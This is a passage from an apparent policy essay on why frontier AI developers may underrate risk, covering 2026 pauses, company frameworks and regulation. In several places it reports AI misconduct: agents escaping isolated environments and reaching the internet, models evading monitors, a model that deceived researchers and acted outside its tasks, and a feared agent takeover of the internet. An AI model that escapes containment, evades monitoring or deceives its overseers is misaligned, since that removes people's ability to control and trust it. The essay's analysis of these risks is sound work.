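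International agreements have been similar. Seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris in November, but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions for it, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The ten Dumfries House Principles followed in December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as principles for "responsible development".

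Companies do have rules of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and "Critical" is the higher of its two for hacking. When a model reaches it, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that on October 27 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it says meets this threshold, with the protections it had built for an earlier model. Those protections may well be good enough, but OpenAI applied the rule itself while it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

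Developers' estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check because there have been no catastrophes to check them against. Suppose a company has released 50 models without a catastrophe. If each had carried a 5 percent risk, there would still have been an 8 percent chance of no catastrophe, so the record can't firmly rule out even a risk that high. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model if that model can do things the first 50 could not.

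Near misses provide some evidence, but people can interpret them differently. In his September essay, Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those that escaped in July, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Another executive could conclude from the July escape that the damage was small and the company has since fixed the flaws.

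Developers also have less to lose than the public does. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, OpenAI's shareholders could lose at most an eighth of that through their shares. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, argues that making companies pay for the harm they cause is vital but not enough. One reason to agree is that some harms are too large for any company to pay for.

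### Reasons to doubt it

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier system, whereas many people can afford to open a restaurant. When fewer companies are deciding independently, there is less chance that one of them makes an extreme error.

However, the existing companies may have been started by a few of the many people who considered it. If the five most optimistic of 100 equally well-informed people had entered, they would have overestimated their prospects by an average of about two standard deviations, whereas the errors of the five with the most money would average zero if money were unrelated to optimism. The small number of developers is therefore reassuring only if people entered because they had the money, rather than because they were the most optimistic.

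Developers also watch one another closely, which should help them notice when they are outliers. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This approach may work, although he is describing the success of his own strategy.

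Knowing how capable rivals are can also make a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models two competitors who each divide their effort between safety and performance. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but put less effort into safety if they learn that they are close. Overall, making capabilities public increases the risk only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they may be close enough to be tempted to neglect safety, but it is unclear whether a lead of a few months would decide the race.

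Investors can refuse to fund a developer whose plans look foolish. They have reason to check whether the developer will make money, but less reason to check whether it could harm people who own no shares. They may even dislike caution. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investor screening therefore protects better against commercial optimism than against optimism about safety.

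### Why a pessimist might build too

Suppose a company expects to gain $100 billion from building a powerful system, and its owners would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. Its chief executive puts the risk at 20 percent. If no other company could build the system, the expected loss from building it would be $200 billion, more than the gain, and she should stay out.

Now suppose four rivals are already building it, and her joining them would raise the total risk from 20 to 21 percent. That adds only $10 billion to her owners' expected loss, so she joins. She is as worried as before, but staying out would no longer prevent most of the danger.

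A more optimistic company head who put the risk at 2 percent would build in either situation. Seeing both companies in the race therefore doesn't show which one the optimist runs. Entry reveals optimism only if the pessimist would have stayed out, and competition from a rival removes her reason for staying out.

A person who cares only about the public can also decide to keep building. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley suggests that Anthropic's leaders might see about an 80 percent chance of success if they build quickly themselves, and perhaps 60 percent if anyone else does. If so, stopping alone would lower the chance of success. The numbers are his guesses, and the conclusion depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals.

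Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Telling the optimist from the pessimist would require asking what each would do if everyone else stopped. Amodei gives part of an answer. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if everyone paused. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, rivalry can't be his only reason for building AI.

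His belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is also more hopeful than some outsiders' views. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which doesn't build frontier systems. Optimist selection predicts that people who build AI will be more optimistic than people who don't, as they are here, but one pair of people is very little evidence, and nobody knows yet which of them is right.

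### What developers did in 2026

Several times in 2026, developers slowed down voluntarily, which gives a partial test of these ideas.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

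The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research separately found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The pause covered training but not new products. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at around the same time, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the pause.

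In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI told Bloomberg, more mildly, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so holding back one version delayed its most advanced line by only weeks.

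Anthropic's delay was longer and, according to Amodei, did not follow any incident. On November 30 he announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). He would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

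Anthropic's six-week training delay may be a larger sacrifice than its length suggests. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about three months of progress the year before. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay.

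Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

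The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise therefore may not mean that investors saw the delay as harmless to the company.

A company that was certain of its safeguards would probably not have done these things. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of caution than Anthropic's, because a safeguard had just failed. OpenAI's pause resembles Atlantic Refining's reaction after winning nearly every tract at one lease sale. Both companies corrected themselves after a quick and obvious signal, but there might be no such signal before a catastrophe.

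Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have stopped because the other did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was delaying its next model, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 while OpenAI was not training. These releases don't show that either company used the other's delay or halt to get ahead in training, because a company can release a model it finished training earlier. Outsiders would need to see the training schedules to know whether either did.

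The joint calls for a slowdown are better evidence of motives. A developer who builds mainly because her rivals do should want a rule that binds all of them, even if she keeps building until one exists. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed in September that development should slow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On the day Amodei announced the delay in model training, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems could become. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

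Amodei's numbers fit this explanation particularly well. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. But he wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The rules aren't identical, because the proposed law covers only models much more capable than their predecessors, but he seems willing to accept a much longer wait if his rivals have to accept it too.

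Amodei could have other reasons for supporting regulation. A company may support rules because it expects to cope with them better than its rivals, and he acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of this. A company also gives up little by supporting a law until legislators pass it.

### Which remedies carry over

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to bidding below one's estimate is to train or release a system only if it looks safe by a wide margin. Suppose each developer in the five-developer example releases its system only if the estimated benefit exceeds the harm by more than 1.13 standard deviations, the threshold calculated earlier for five parties. The chance that at least one releases the harmful system then falls from 58 to 8 percent if their errors are independent, and from 33 to 5 percent if their errors are mostly shared.

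But caution doesn't protect an AI developer as it does an oil company. If a cautious oil company's rivals overpay for a tract, the rivals bear the loss. An AI developer that holds back alone gives up revenue and can still be harmed by a catastrophe that a rival causes. A higher bar therefore does the most good when every developer adopts it, which is a reason to put it in law.

Reference class forecasting applies less well to frontier AI, because there are no finished superhuman AI projects to learn from. Forecasters could use the record of other dangerous technologies, but people would disagree about which ones are similar enough, and the choice could determine the forecast.

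The method could still improve smaller forecasts. Developers can measure how often a model escapes its isolated environment, how many security flaws a review misses, or how late a safeguard is. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. If its engineers had written down beforehand how many they expected to find, they would know whether they tend to be too optimistic about security. Each company could do this without waiting for a law or for other companies.

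Staged approval by outsiders has the clearest counterpart. Amodei wants mandatory rules, which he compares to those for aircraft and drugs. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Starting this early matters because an AI system, unlike a drug that has no effect until someone takes it, can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped during a test.

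Drug regulators also have a better test, because counting deaths in a trial is more direct than any available way to measure whether an AI system would one day escape human control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* expresses doubt that audits will have much force and concern that companies could game written risk reports. It also says that developers have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

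An outside reviewer is most useful if her mistakes differ from the developers'. Suppose all five developers have wrongly judged the system safe, and a reviewer whose estimates are as accurate as theirs must decide whether to allow it. If her errors are independent of theirs, she will agree with them 16 percent of the time. If she relies on the same tests and her errors have a correlation of 0.75 with theirs, she will agree 87 percent of the time. So it is important that reviewers can run their own tests instead of only reading the company's results.

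An approval requirement also affects only the companies it covers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but in Emery and colleagues' model the competitors who are behind cut the most corners, so the exemption could become a problem if a smaller company began to catch up. American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, who by Amodei's estimate are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Lifland argues that a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small would probably need an international agreement.
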